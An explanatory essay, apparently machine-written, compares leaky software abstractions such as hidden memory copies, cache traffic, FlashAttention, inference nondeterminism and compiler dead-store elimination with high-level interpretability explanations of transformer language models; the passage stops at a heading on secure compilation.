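# Leaky abstractions and neural network explanations: can a high-level account miss hidden data movement?

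## What is being compared?

In software engineering, a leaky abstraction is a simplified description of a system that hides details that still affect the people relying on it. Researchers also use simplified descriptions for neural networks. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and researchers describe what it does in terms of names, facts, grammar or the steps of an algorithm. The question is whether such a description can leave out a path that information takes through the network, much as a line of code can leave out the copying a computer does to run it.

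In NumPy, the usual Python library for tables of numbers, the line `y = x.reshape(6)` lays out a table of six numbers in a single row. Often this copies nothing, and the result is what NumPy's *Copies and views* page calls a view, a new way of reading numbers that stay where they were. But if an earlier line transposed the table (swapped its rows and columns), the same line copies all six numbers into new memory. Copying six numbers doesn't matter, but copying six billion may make the program run out of memory, and the line doesn't show whether it will copy.

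The neural network example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, which continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A natural explanation is that the network recognises the name and repeats it, which is true but leaves out how the name got to the second "Aunt", six words later, where the network makes its prediction. It also leaves out why this word was moved and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found this problem in their own group's earlier diagrams, which showed "Sally" leading straight to "Sally" and little else. They judged that this was not a useful explanation.

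### Abstraction, contract, leak

The software developer Joel Spolsky described the programming problem in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, a 2002 essay on his website Joel on Software. He defines an abstraction as "a simplification of something much more complicated", and his main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP runs on top of IP, which sends data in small packets and guarantees nothing about them. Packets can be lost, damaged, or delivered in the wrong order. TCP uses only these packets, but it checks what arrives, requests replacements for missing or damaged packets, and restores the order. Programmers can therefore ignore packets and rely on TCP's promise that whatever one end sends will reach the other end intact. Such a promise is a contract, meaning something the designer of an abstraction promises will hold whatever happens underneath.

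Spolsky then admits to a fib. If a pet snake chews through the network cable, the message doesn't arrive. If the computer is on an overloaded hub, TCP still works, but slowly. He calls both of these leaks, but only the chewed cable breaks the guarantee as he first stated it, because that guarantee didn't cover speed. The silent copy in NumPy is like the overloaded hub, in that the answer is right but the copy takes extra time and memory.

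Spolsky's law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." The qualifier "to some degree" matters because Spolsky thinks abstractions fail sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and he grants that they save programmers time. If the law holds for explanations of neural networks, we learn little by finding that one of them leaks somewhere. It would be more useful to know how much it leaks and whether the leak affects anyone who relies on the explanation.

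### How information gets around in a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. At every position the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. (The numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input, in the stream or anywhere else, are its activations.)

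Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and Attn and MLP are the layer's two components. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original input plus everything that any component has written so far. Elhage and colleagues draw a consequence that matters for tracing routes: once a layer has written something, it stays there until a later layer actively removes it. Layer 3 can leave a result that nothing uses until layer 40. And because a single head works with only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions of it, many such messages can sit side by side without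 disturbing one another.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies the same function at each position separately, so it can transform what is already at a position but cannot fetch anything from another. Attention heads do the fetching, and each layer runs several in parallel. A head reads from the stream at some positions and writes to it at another. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's arithmetic splits into two parts.

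The query-key half sets where the head looks. It gives every pair of positions a score, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, for how strongly position $i$ should draw on position $j$, and then converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one for each $i$. The output-value half sets what the head carries. At position $i$ the head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the stream, which is a weighted mixture of material from the positions it looked at, passed through a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$. Some heads look in places that a linguist would recognise. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), another survey, recounts early work on the language model BERT, where certain heads linked verbs to their direct objects and others linked nouns to their determiners. The separation of the two halves means that an explanation can get one of them right and miss the other. "Sally came from the earlier Sally" is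 correct about what the heads carried. It leaves out why they looked there.

Within a single pass through a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but its prediction can't depend on the word before "Barack", because it has no heads to carry information from that position. The only other route is between passes, when the token a model produces becomes part of its next input, and that token is visible in the text.

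In the "Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found that attention heads move information twice. At the first "Sally", some heads read from the "Aunt" just before it and write to the stream that this is the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads give high scores to names, especially names of aunts or uncles, so they read from the "Sally" position and bring the name forward. The natural explanation roughly covers the second movement but doesn't account for the first.

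### What counts as a high-level explanation

Every operation in a neural network can be inspected, so in one sense the network needs no explanation. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on explanation methods, one can walk through the mathematics step by step and be perfectly accurate. But that won't help anyone who wants to know whether the model is safe to deploy. A high-level explanation describes the computation in terms of concepts or algorithm steps, not individual numbers. Leaving out detail is what makes it easier to understand, so the omission is not in itself a flaw.

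Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use the programmer's word and call such an explanation a "computational abstraction". They define it as an algorithm together with its location in the network. Their example is a vision network that recognises rectangles. Some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component confirms that there are four right angles. Somebody could get the algorithm right and still be wrong about which neurons do the confirming, or about what else feeds into them.

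High-level explanations come in several forms. The simplest is a named concept, where a researcher finds a feature in the activations and gives it a label such as "refusal" or "name of an aunt". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations, in practice often a direction, that is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. They caution that a direction steering a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only place where the model encodes refusal, and that other structures affecting refusals may have gone unnoticed.

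A feature graph uses arrows to show how many features influence one another, from the prompt to the output. The diagrams that showed "Sally" leading straight to "Sally" were feature graphs. An algorithm hypothesis names steps and intermediate results, for example that a network adds two numbers and then adds a third to the sum.

The newest form is a written description of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) places their method in a growing family of "activation verbalisers".

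### Reaching in and changing a number

Observing activations is a poor test of any of these explanations, because an activation can correlate with a concept without affecting the output. The better test is an intervention, in which the experimenter changes something inside the network partway through a run and observes the effect on the output.

The Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a network that correctly adds three numbers. Someone proposes that it adds the first two, stores the sum, and then adds the third. Given 1, 3 and 5, the network outputs 9, and the hypothesis implies that it stores a 4 along the way. Given 4, 5 and 6, it outputs 15 and should store a 9. An experimenter then reruns the first input, but replaces the internal value that supposedly holds the 4 with the corresponding value from the second run. If the hypothesis is right and the experimenter has picked the right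 spot, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. That answer is wrong for both inputs and would be hard to get by accident. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, and the theory of causal abstraction formalizes the idea that the hypothesis's predictions should match the network's outputs across all inputs.

The same operation can show that a part does nothing. If the experimenter repeatedly swaps another internal value and the output never changes, that value plays no role in the sum, whatever it correlates with.

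### Bytes and information

"Data movement" can mean two largely unrelated things. Physical data movement is the transfer of bytes between memories, caches and processors. Information movement is the passing of information between layers, positions or components of the network, and it does not depend on the hardware.

An experiment with GPT-2, an older language model, separates the physical movement of data from the movement of information between positions. The standard way to compute attention writes the full table of scores for every pair of positions to the graphics processor's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes the weights out and reads those back too. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) processes the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip, and keeps running totals so that the final weights are exact. For the medium-sized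 GPT-2, this cut memory traffic by about nine-tenths, from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the amount of arithmetic rose slightly. Every head still attended to the same positions and carried the same content, so an explanation of GPT-2 in terms of concepts would not need to change.

The LessWrong post *three levels for large language model cognition* puts the boundary in a similar place. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's division of a system into task, algorithm and hardware, with memory chips at the hardware level and the findings of interpretability research at the algorithm level. The post also calls Marr's scheme itself a leaky abstraction when applied to language models, because the boundaries between levels are not strict. That is a different problem from losing track of where information goes. The comparison between code and explanations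 is inexact because it mostly concerns the movement of information, while the hidden movement in programming is typically of bytes.

### What a yes would look like

An explanation leaks in the relevant way if information that affects the network's behaviour travels by a route that the explanation omits. Extra memory traffic doesn't count, and neither does an internal value that an experimenter can swap freely without changing the output. False statements are a separate fault, because they mislead through what the explanation includes rather than what it omits. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, given a text about a historical dynasty, their written descriptions may include a false claim that the text mentions a particular king. Someone who claims only that Haiku will answer "Sally" hasn't described a route at all, so that claim doesn't leak in this sense either.

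By this standard, the natural explanation of "Sally" leaks. Kamath and colleagues took a set of heads that link the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" position, but only for the query-key half of those heads. The name was still available to copy, but the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. So information from the first "Aunt" affects the answer by a route that the explanation "recognises the name and repeats it" leaves out.

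Barez and colleagues put incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis in general, including analyses that rest on careful interventions. The concern therefore applies to more than a single casual sentence, which could fairly be called an easy target. A researcher can find a pathway that contributes to a behaviour without finding the others that contribute too, and then can't easily tell whether that pathway would be enough by itself.

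## How does high-level code move data that the programmer never sees?

A programmer can check whether NumPy's `reshape` copied anything. Most data movement inside a computer is harder to notice because no line of the program specifies it. It happens whenever the processor needs a number that is still in main memory.

### Adding up a table

Suppose a C program adds up a table of whole numbers with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The table holds 100 million numbers of eight bytes each, or 0.8 GB, and its rows are stored one after another in memory. The program can add the numbers row by row or column by column. The two versions differ only in which of two loops is on the outside, and they give the same total because the order in which whole numbers are added doesn't affect their sum.

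The two versions move very different amounts of data. A processor fetches data from main memory in cache lines, usually blocks of 64 bytes, and holds each line for a while in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. One line has room for eight of these numbers. When the program goes along a row, it uses all eight before it needs another line, so the whole sum takes 12.5 million fetches and moves each byte once, 0.8 GB in all.

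When the program reads down a column, each number is 80,000 bytes after the previous one, in a different cache line. The program reads one number from each of 10,000 lines before it returns to the top row to start the second column. Those lines take up 640 KB. If the cache is smaller than that and discards the least recently used line first, it will have discarded the first line by the time the program returns to it. Each of the 100 million reads then needs its own fetch, and the processor moves 6.4 GB to add up 0.8 GB of numbers.

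*Cache-Friendly Code*, a set of New York University lecture slides by Li, gives the example of a table with six rows and eight columns and a cache that holds four lines, each containing one row. When the processor reads along the rows, it fetches six lines, and the other 42 numbers are already in the cache when it reads them. When it reads down the columns, the fifth row's line replaces the first row's, the sixth replaces the second's, and all 48 reads need a fetch.

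Moving eight times as much data needn't take eight times as long. *Memory Locality*, a programmer's notes, gives NumPy timings for a table of this size: 44.9 milliseconds to add up each row and 60.8 to add up each column. One likely reason for the small gap is that NumPy can choose the order in which it reads the table. It can go along the rows while keeping 10,000 running column totals, so asking for column sums may never trigger the bad access pattern. A plain C++ loop lacks this protection. In the same notes, a loop that touched a million numbers in random order took about four times as long as one that went straight through them.

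The language defines `a[i][j]` as the number in row `i` and column `j`. It doesn't specify how far that number has to travel, so both loops fit the definition. According to Netlib's *Data Movement* (1994), a page from the guide to the linear algebra library LAPACK, a Fortran programmer "has no explicit control over these types of data movement", but can often influence them by giving the algorithm a suitable structure. *Trends in Data Locality Abstractions for HPC Systems* (Unat, Dubey and colleagues, 2017) still listed caches among the memories that programmers can't manage directly. Transistors use less energy as they shrink but wires don't, and by then, according to the survey, moving data had become the dominant factor in both the speed and the energy use of large scientific computers.

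The program's output is the same whichever loop the programmer wrote, so finding the leak requires measuring something else. A profiler records which parts of a running program use time, memory or cache fetches. The University of Oregon's *Data Access Pattern Problems*, part of the manual for a cache profiler, lists the wrong-way loop as a standard fault, recognisable because the program uses one element from each cache line before moving on to the next.

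### Chrome's strings

C++ has two common ways to pass text between functions. A `std::string` owns the memory that holds its characters, while a `char*` is only the address where the characters begin. Getting the address from a string takes almost no work. Making a string from an address usually requires allocating memory and copying every character into it, though very short strings fit inside the string object itself and need no allocation. The compiler inserts this conversion wherever a function expects a string and receives an address, and the call looks the same as one that needs no conversion.

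Khalil (2014), in *Be careful when using std::string*, told Chrome's developers that the browser made nearly 25,000 memory allocations for every key a user pressed in the address bar, and that strings caused almost half of all allocations in the browser's main process. Some code passed a string as an address, and the receiving function then built a new string from it. Other code built a temporary set to look up one value, or let a list grow gradually even though its final size was known from the start. Three patches removed about a tenth of all the allocations.

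The team found the copies while investigating a lag in the address bar, according to Chris Hamilton, who worked with Khalil. The lag appeared in a special build of Chrome that checks for memory errors, which makes each allocation slower. Ordinary builds ran the same wasteful code, but their allocations were fast enough that the waste went unnoticed.

The thread also shows why a caller can't easily rule out such a copy. Chrome had a type called `StringPiece`, an address plus a length, which refers to existing characters without copying them. Viet-Trung Luu pointed out that it helps only if every function further down accepts it too. If one of them requires a `std::string`, the program has to make the copy there, perhaps several times, and it would have been better for the outer function to take a `std::string` too. So whether a call copies data can depend on code that the programmer calling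 it has never read and that someone may later change.

Another developer, Ryan Sleevi, asked how much processor time all this took, and nobody in the 2014 thread knew. Sleevi mentioned a figure of 50 nanoseconds for allocating and freeing a piece of memory with a fast allocator. At that rate 25,000 allocations take about 1.25 milliseconds, which a person typing wouldn't notice. But that excludes the time spent copying characters. Hamilton also thought Chrome was already close to the point where threads waiting on one another for memory would cause visible delays.

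A measurement of processor time did appear in May 2026, when Yu (2026) asked in *Evaluating ROI of codebase-wide reduction of std::string copies* whether removing redundant copies throughout Chrome was worthwhile. Kyle Charbonneau profiled the browser process of a beta version on Windows and listed four functions that create strings or manage their memory. They accounted for 0.233, 0.127, 0.099 and 0.073 per cent of the samples, or about 0.5 per cent together. This is a rough estimate of the time spent on redundant copies, because some of those strings were surely necessary and some of the time spent on unnecessary ones may be recorded under other functions. But the estimate would have to be far too low for the copies to be a serious problem.

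Charbonneau concluded that only the copies that appear most often in the profile were worth fixing. Colin Blundell thought developers had better uses for their time. Yu argued that, with three billion users each pressing 100 keys a day, saving ten string copies per keystroke would avoid three trillion copies daily. By Yu's own estimate, which came from Google's Gemini, that would save about 8 kilowatt-hours, less than a typical American home uses in a day. Avoiding copies can also make the finished program significantly larger, as it did when Daniel Cheng used a tool to rewrite string concatenation across the codebase into a form that avoids temporary copies.

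Yu also remembered the 2014 figure as 25,000 strings per keystroke, when Khalil had counted allocations of every kind. Even the correct figure is evidence only that the hidden activity occurred. Finding a leak and measuring whether it matters are separate tasks, and in Chrome's case they needed different tools. Similarly, finding a route that an explanation of a neural network omits doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour depends on it.

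### Declaring a transfer

Some hidden data movement is easier to catch because the software keeps a list of the permitted ways to request it. JAX is a Python library from Google for numerical work on graphics processors and similar chips. These chips, called devices in JAX, usually have their own memory, separate from the host computer's. Even a simple line like `print(z)` may have to fetch `z` from the device first.

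JAX's *Transfer guard* documentation divides such transfers into explicit and implicit ones. A transfer is explicit if the programmer calls `jax.device_get` or a function in the `jax.device_put` family, and implicit otherwise. JAX allows both by default. The "log" setting records implicit transfers but lets them happen, while "disallow" stops the program with an error when one occurs. Two stricter settings also log or block explicit transfers. The programmer can also guard a single direction, such as from device to host.

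The documentation's example has three numbers, `x`, `y` and `z`, all on the device. The program prints `x` and then switches on "disallow". Printing `x` again works because the first print already copied its value to the host. Fetching `y` works because the program explicitly calls `device_get`. Printing `z` fails because it needs a transfer that the program didn't explicitly request. The lines that print `x` and `z` have the same form, and whether each needs a transfer depends on what the program did earlier, much as whether NumPy's `reshape` copies can depend on an earlier transpose.

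The guard can tell intended from unintended transfers without inferring what the programmer meant, because the designers of JAX decided in advance what counts as requesting one. Standard C has no way to request a cache line explicitly, so every fetch is implicit, and a guard that forbade implicit fetches would stop the program from running. Even in JAX, the guard always allows fetches from the device when the device is the ordinary processor, whatever the setting, and its definition of a transfer excludes traffic between memory and cache.

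### Attention as a line of code

A programmer can write the attention step of a transformer in one line too. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, it is

$$O = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)\,V$$

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. The head computes scores from Q and K, softmax turns the scores into weights, and V holds the information that the head moves.

For a text of 8,192 tokens, with a head width of 128 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, Q, K, V and the output O each have 8,192 × 128 entries and take up about 2 MB. The table of scores has one entry for every pair of tokens, or 8,192 × 8,192 entries, and takes up 134 MB. It is only an intermediate result in the formula, yet it is sixteen times the size of Q, K, V and O combined. The standard method moves a table of this size four times, twice for the scores and twice for the weights, which adds up to 537 MB of traffic for one head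 in one layer.

A graphics processor has faster memory on the chip, but not enough of it. The A100, the model that Dao and colleagues used in 2022, has 192 KB in each of its 108 processing units, about 20 MB in total. Splitting the table into blocks is the obvious remedy, and softmax seems to stand in its way, because each weight depends on every score in its row. FlashAttention gets around this with some algebra. For one token, with scores $s_j$ and rows $v_j$ of V, the output is

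$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The top and the bottom are both plain sums, so a program can build them up block by block and divide at the end. The only complication is that $e^{s_j}$ can become too large for the computer to represent. Programs therefore subtract the largest score $m$ from every $s_j$ first, which changes the top and bottom by the same factor and leaves the result alone. A program that has seen only some of the blocks doesn't know the largest score yet, so it uses the largest so far and makes a correction whenever a larger one turns up. In slightly simplified form, with $\ell$ for the bottom sum, $a$ for the top sum and $B$ for the new block, the step is

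$$m' = \max\big(m, \max_{j\in B} s_j\big)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j\in B} e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad a' = e^{m-m'}a + \sum_{j\in B} e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block, the output is $a/\ell$. The chip has used every score without the full table ever being stored. Dao and colleagues proved that the result equals the one-line formula and that the extra memory needed grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas the standard method's grows with the square of that number. During training, the program needs the attention weights again to calculate how to adjust the model. FlashAttention recomputes them from Q and K on the chip, which is faster than fetching them from main memory.

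Someone writing ordinary PyTorch or TensorFlow could do none of this, because neither gave fine-grained control over memory. Dao and colleagues avoided this limit, which the Fortran programmer also faced, by writing directly for the graphics processor in CUDA, a lower-level language. The saving shortened waiting times and also made inputs of 16,000 tokens practical, which let them train the first transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test of very long inputs.

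Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues published the current version, *FlashAttention-4*, in March 2026 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It computes the same formula as in 2022, but with a different bottleneck. Blackwell chips multiply matrices about twice as fast as the previous generation, while the unit that computes exponentials and the fast on-chip memory run at the same speed as before. Zadouri and colleagues calculated that for a block of 128 by 128 scores, the exponentials now take 1,024 clock cycles, as long as the matrix multiplications. Their program therefore computes some of the exponentials with a polynomial approximation, on a part of the chip that would otherwise be underused. It runs up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library. By September, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, had increased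 the speed by another 7.3 per cent on average, although one of the four kinds of run they tested became slightly slower.

### When the order of addition changes the text

Dao and colleagues' proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round to a fixed number of significant digits. Adding a small number to a very large one can therefore lose the small one completely. In Python, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the computer does the addition first and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

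Differences of this size can change what a language model writes. Users who want repeatable answers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the token with the highest score, but in practice the answers still vary. Horace He showed that this variation can't come mainly from a graphics processor running thousands of calculations at once and adding up the results in the unpredictable order they finish, as many people had thought. The same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave identical results 1,000 times in a row, and the operations that a language model uses to produce text generally don't add results in order of arrival.

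The rounding depends on how many other people are using the server. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each processing unit can take one request and add up its numbers from beginning to end. If the batch is small, that would leave most units with nothing to do, so the software divides one request's sum among several units and adds their partial results afterwards. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding. The server would produce the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others.

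Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The lab gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines that depend on batch size with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

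Both birthplaces are correct, and the model presumably rated them almost equally. Its concepts could explain why these two were the leading candidates, but not which would win on a given run, because that depended on how busy the server was. The physical level therefore affects the output in a way that neither the model's code nor an account of its concepts would show. Other users' requests affect the output only through the size of the batch, not through their words, and the effect shows in the text only when two tokens are nearly tied.

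Rounding differences can matter more in training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers with the model and another uses those answers to update it. The two programs round differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems, the model's reward collapsed partway through unless the lab corrected for the mismatch. Once the lab made the two programs produce identical probabilities, down to the last bit, training ran smoothly without the correction.

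PyTorch has a safeguard that resembles JAX's transfer guard. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes, a programmer can tell PyTorch to use deterministic versions of its operations and to raise an error where none exists. This wouldn't catch the variation that users notice when batch size changes, because each operation gives the same result every time for a batch of a given size.

Keeping the order of addition fixed makes the software slower. With one graphics processor and a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on He's first deterministic version and 42 seconds on a later version with an improved attention routine. *CoRun* (2026) avoids rewriting most of the routines by padding every batch to the same size while the model generates text, so the software doesn't switch methods.

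Other developers have since built deterministic modes into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) defined what such a mode should guarantee. For a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and the same starting state for choosing tokens must give bit-for-bit identical scores, whatever else the server is doing. They then varied the batch, the way the server cuts a long prompt into pieces, and its reuse of earlier work. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, with one of the two attention routines tested, it matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the prompt was cut differently. Qin and colleagues note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug for a given use. Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven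 models, and they backed it with machine-checked proofs, but it is still slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Even a server handling one request at a time for a single user can give different answers to the same request. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, most servers reuse the keys and values (the rows of K and V) they have already computed for that text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an "implicit promise" that this reuse can't be detected from outside the server. The study ran models on 80 tasks that involved several rounds of calling software tools, with reuse switched on and off. Without reuse, every run repeated exactly, down to the probability of each token. Reuse changed the course Qwen2.5-7B took in 37.4 per cent of tasks, and in 82.5 per cent when the server ran a version compressed to about four bits per number. The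 server was still deterministic in that restoring the stored values restored the answer, but those values aren't part of the request and a user can't specify them. One server's command for erasing them reported success but left them in place.

Whether the leak matters depends on what someone wants from the model. On school math problems, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. Someone comparing average scores could therefore ignore the leak, but someone investigating why an agent made a particular tool call might be unable to reproduce the call.

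## When does a correct description still leave out something that matters?

In the examples so far, hidden data movement took extra time or changed a model's answer. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can cause a different kind of leak, in which the compiled program gives the right answers, often faster, but leaves a secret in memory.

### A key that stays in memory

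Suppose a function in C reads a secret key, uses it, and clears it before returning:

```
key = read_key();
use(key);
key = 0;
return;
```

The programmer sets `key` to zero as a precaution. A flaw elsewhere in the program might let an attacker read memory that should be off limits, or a crash might save the program's memory to a file. If the key is gone by then, neither will expose it.

An optimising compiler checks, for each assignment, whether any later statement could read the stored value. Nothing reads `key` after it is set to zero, so the assignment is a "dead store", and the compiler deletes it to save an instruction. GCC, a widely used C compiler, does this by default whenever optimisation is on. When the function returns, the processor usually just moves a pointer that marks the top of the stack, the region of memory that holds local variables. The key stays in memory until another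 function overwrites it.

The deletion doesn't change the function's output for any input. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that the deletion is also legal, because the C standard doesn't treat the contents of unreachable memory as part of a program's meaning. Strictly speaking, the source code isn't a false description of the key either. Once the function has returned, C no longer has a variable called `key`, so the language has no way to describe what is left in that memory.

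Programmers have known since at least 2002 that compilers can remove code meant to clear sensitive data from memory. That year, someone filed a GCC bug report titled "Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security". In January 2016, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, fixed a flaw that let a malicious server read users' private keys. The keys were exposed partly because attempts to clear memory had failed. Yang and colleagues examined eleven security projects that had their own memory-clearing functions. Four used a flawed technique, four had a sound one but didn't use it consistently, and three used a sound one consistently. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) reported that compilers had removed memory-clearing calls from some teams' entries in a security competition for small devices.

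A special clearing function isn't always a lasting fix either. Linux developers replaced an ordinary clearing call with `memzero_explicit`, and later had to patch that function twice, once because of the GCC compiler and once because of Clang. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues collected 122 security bugs that compilers had introduced without breaking the rules of the language. In 27 of them, the compiler broke a property that the language doesn't describe, and 21 of those involved sensitive data being left or put where it shouldn't be. The other 95 came from assumptions that compilers make about the code. In *CISB-Bench*, Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition that includes plain compiler errors, and classed only 8 of 280 bugs mainly as failures in handling sensitive data. Neither collection is a random sample, but leftover secrets are clearly only part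 of a larger problem.

### What the proofs cover

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) argues that an optimisation formally proved correct, such as dead store elimination, can still break a security guarantee because the proof relies on a model of the machine that leaves out what the attacker looks at.

A correctness proof compares the states a program goes through before and after the optimisation, so it needs a definition of a state. In the usual model, which D'Silva and colleagues call the source machine, a state consists of the values of variables, the stack, and any other memory the program has requested. When a function returns, its local variables disappear from the model. The leftover key isn't in the model, so the proof can't detect a difference in it.

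They describe the comparison as a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. The analyst picks a run of the compiled program that ends in a state an observer can see. The writer has to find a run of the original program that looks the same to that observer. If the writer can always do this, and can also do it with the two programs swapped, the programs are equivalent. The writer wins the game for dead store elimination on the source machine. But if the two play on a model of the processor's assembly language, with an observer who can see leftover memory, the analyst can pick a run that ends with the key on the stack. The writer can't match it, because every run of the original program ends with a zero there. The proof method works in both games, and it finds the leak once the model includes the memory.

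An observer here is anyone or anything that measures a system, and what matters is what it can measure. D'Silva and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny programs. One sets `x` to 5 and `y` to `x + 1`, and the other sets `x` to 3 and `y` to `x + 3`. An observer who sees only whether the values are odd or even can't tell the programs apart, even if the observer also counts the statements they execute. An observer who sees only the final value of `y` can't either, because it is 6 in both. An observer who sees all the final values can, because `x` differs.

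Their paper sorts the security failures into persistent state, undefined behaviour and side channels. Persistent state means data that stays in memory longer than the programmer intended. Dead store elimination can cause this, and so can inlining, where the compiler copies a function's code into its caller. The two then share one area of the stack, so a secret that should have lasted for a short call can last as long as the caller runs. A compiler may also reorder code so that a secret the source loads only after checking the program's privileges is loaded before the check, then erased if the check fails.

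Undefined behaviour covers operations that the language gives no meaning to, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. Compilers may assume that these operations never happen, so they may delete a check that a programmer placed after the addition to detect overflow. This example fits the comparison with explanations less well, because the program's visible behaviour can change when the overflow does happen.

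A side channel reveals information through something other than the output, such as running time. In one example, a function takes one branch if part of a key has a certain value and another branch if it doesn't. The programmer writes both branches with three multiplications and three additions so that they take equally long. In the second branch the three calculations are identical, so the compiler changes the code to do the calculation once and multiply the result by three. Anyone with a precise enough clock can then learn which branch ran, and so learn something about the key.

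### Full abstraction

A correct compiler preserves what each program computes. Full abstraction is a stronger requirement on pairs of programs. A compiler is fully abstract if two source programs are indistinguishable to every source-level observer exactly when their compiled versions are indistinguishable to every observer at the level of the compiled code. *Towards a Fully Abstract Compiler Using Micro-Policies* (2015) describes this as a low-level attacker being able to tell apart exactly the same programs as a high-level attacker.

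Observers in this definition are themselves programs, called contexts, that run together with the program under test. Abate, Busi and Tsampas (2020), in *Fully Abstract and Robust Compilation*, write the condition in a form equivalent to

$$\big(\forall C_S:\; C_S[P_1]\approx C_S[P_2]\big)\iff\big(\forall C_T:\; C_T[P_1{\downarrow}]\approx C_T[P_2{\downarrow}]\big)$$

where $P{\downarrow}$ is the compiled version of $P$, $C_S$ and $C_T$ are source-level and target-level contexts, and $\approx$ means that the results look the same.

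*Formal Approaches to Secure Compilation* (Ahmed, 2018) gives a Java class for a bank account, with a private balance that starts at 0 and a single method that adds a deposit to it. If a second version started the balance at 100, other Java code couldn't tell the two apart, because it can't read a private field (leaving aside special features for getting around this) and no method returns the balance.

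Now suppose a compiler translates both versions into C. The balance becomes an ordinary field in a C structure, and C has no private fields, so any C code that has the account's address can read 0 in one version and 100 in the other. The translation is correct, since deposits work as they should, but it isn't fully abstract. If the C code could only call the deposit function, the two versions would be indistinguishable again.

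Even full abstraction protects only the properties covered by the chosen definition of "looks the same." Abate and colleagues describe source functions that take true or false and return a number. The compiled versions accept any whole number, return the original answers for 0 and 1, and return 42 for everything else. Two compiled functions agree exactly when their source functions do, so the compiler is fully abstract. Yet a function that never returned 42 in the source returns it for almost every input after compilation.

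### Secure compilation in 2026

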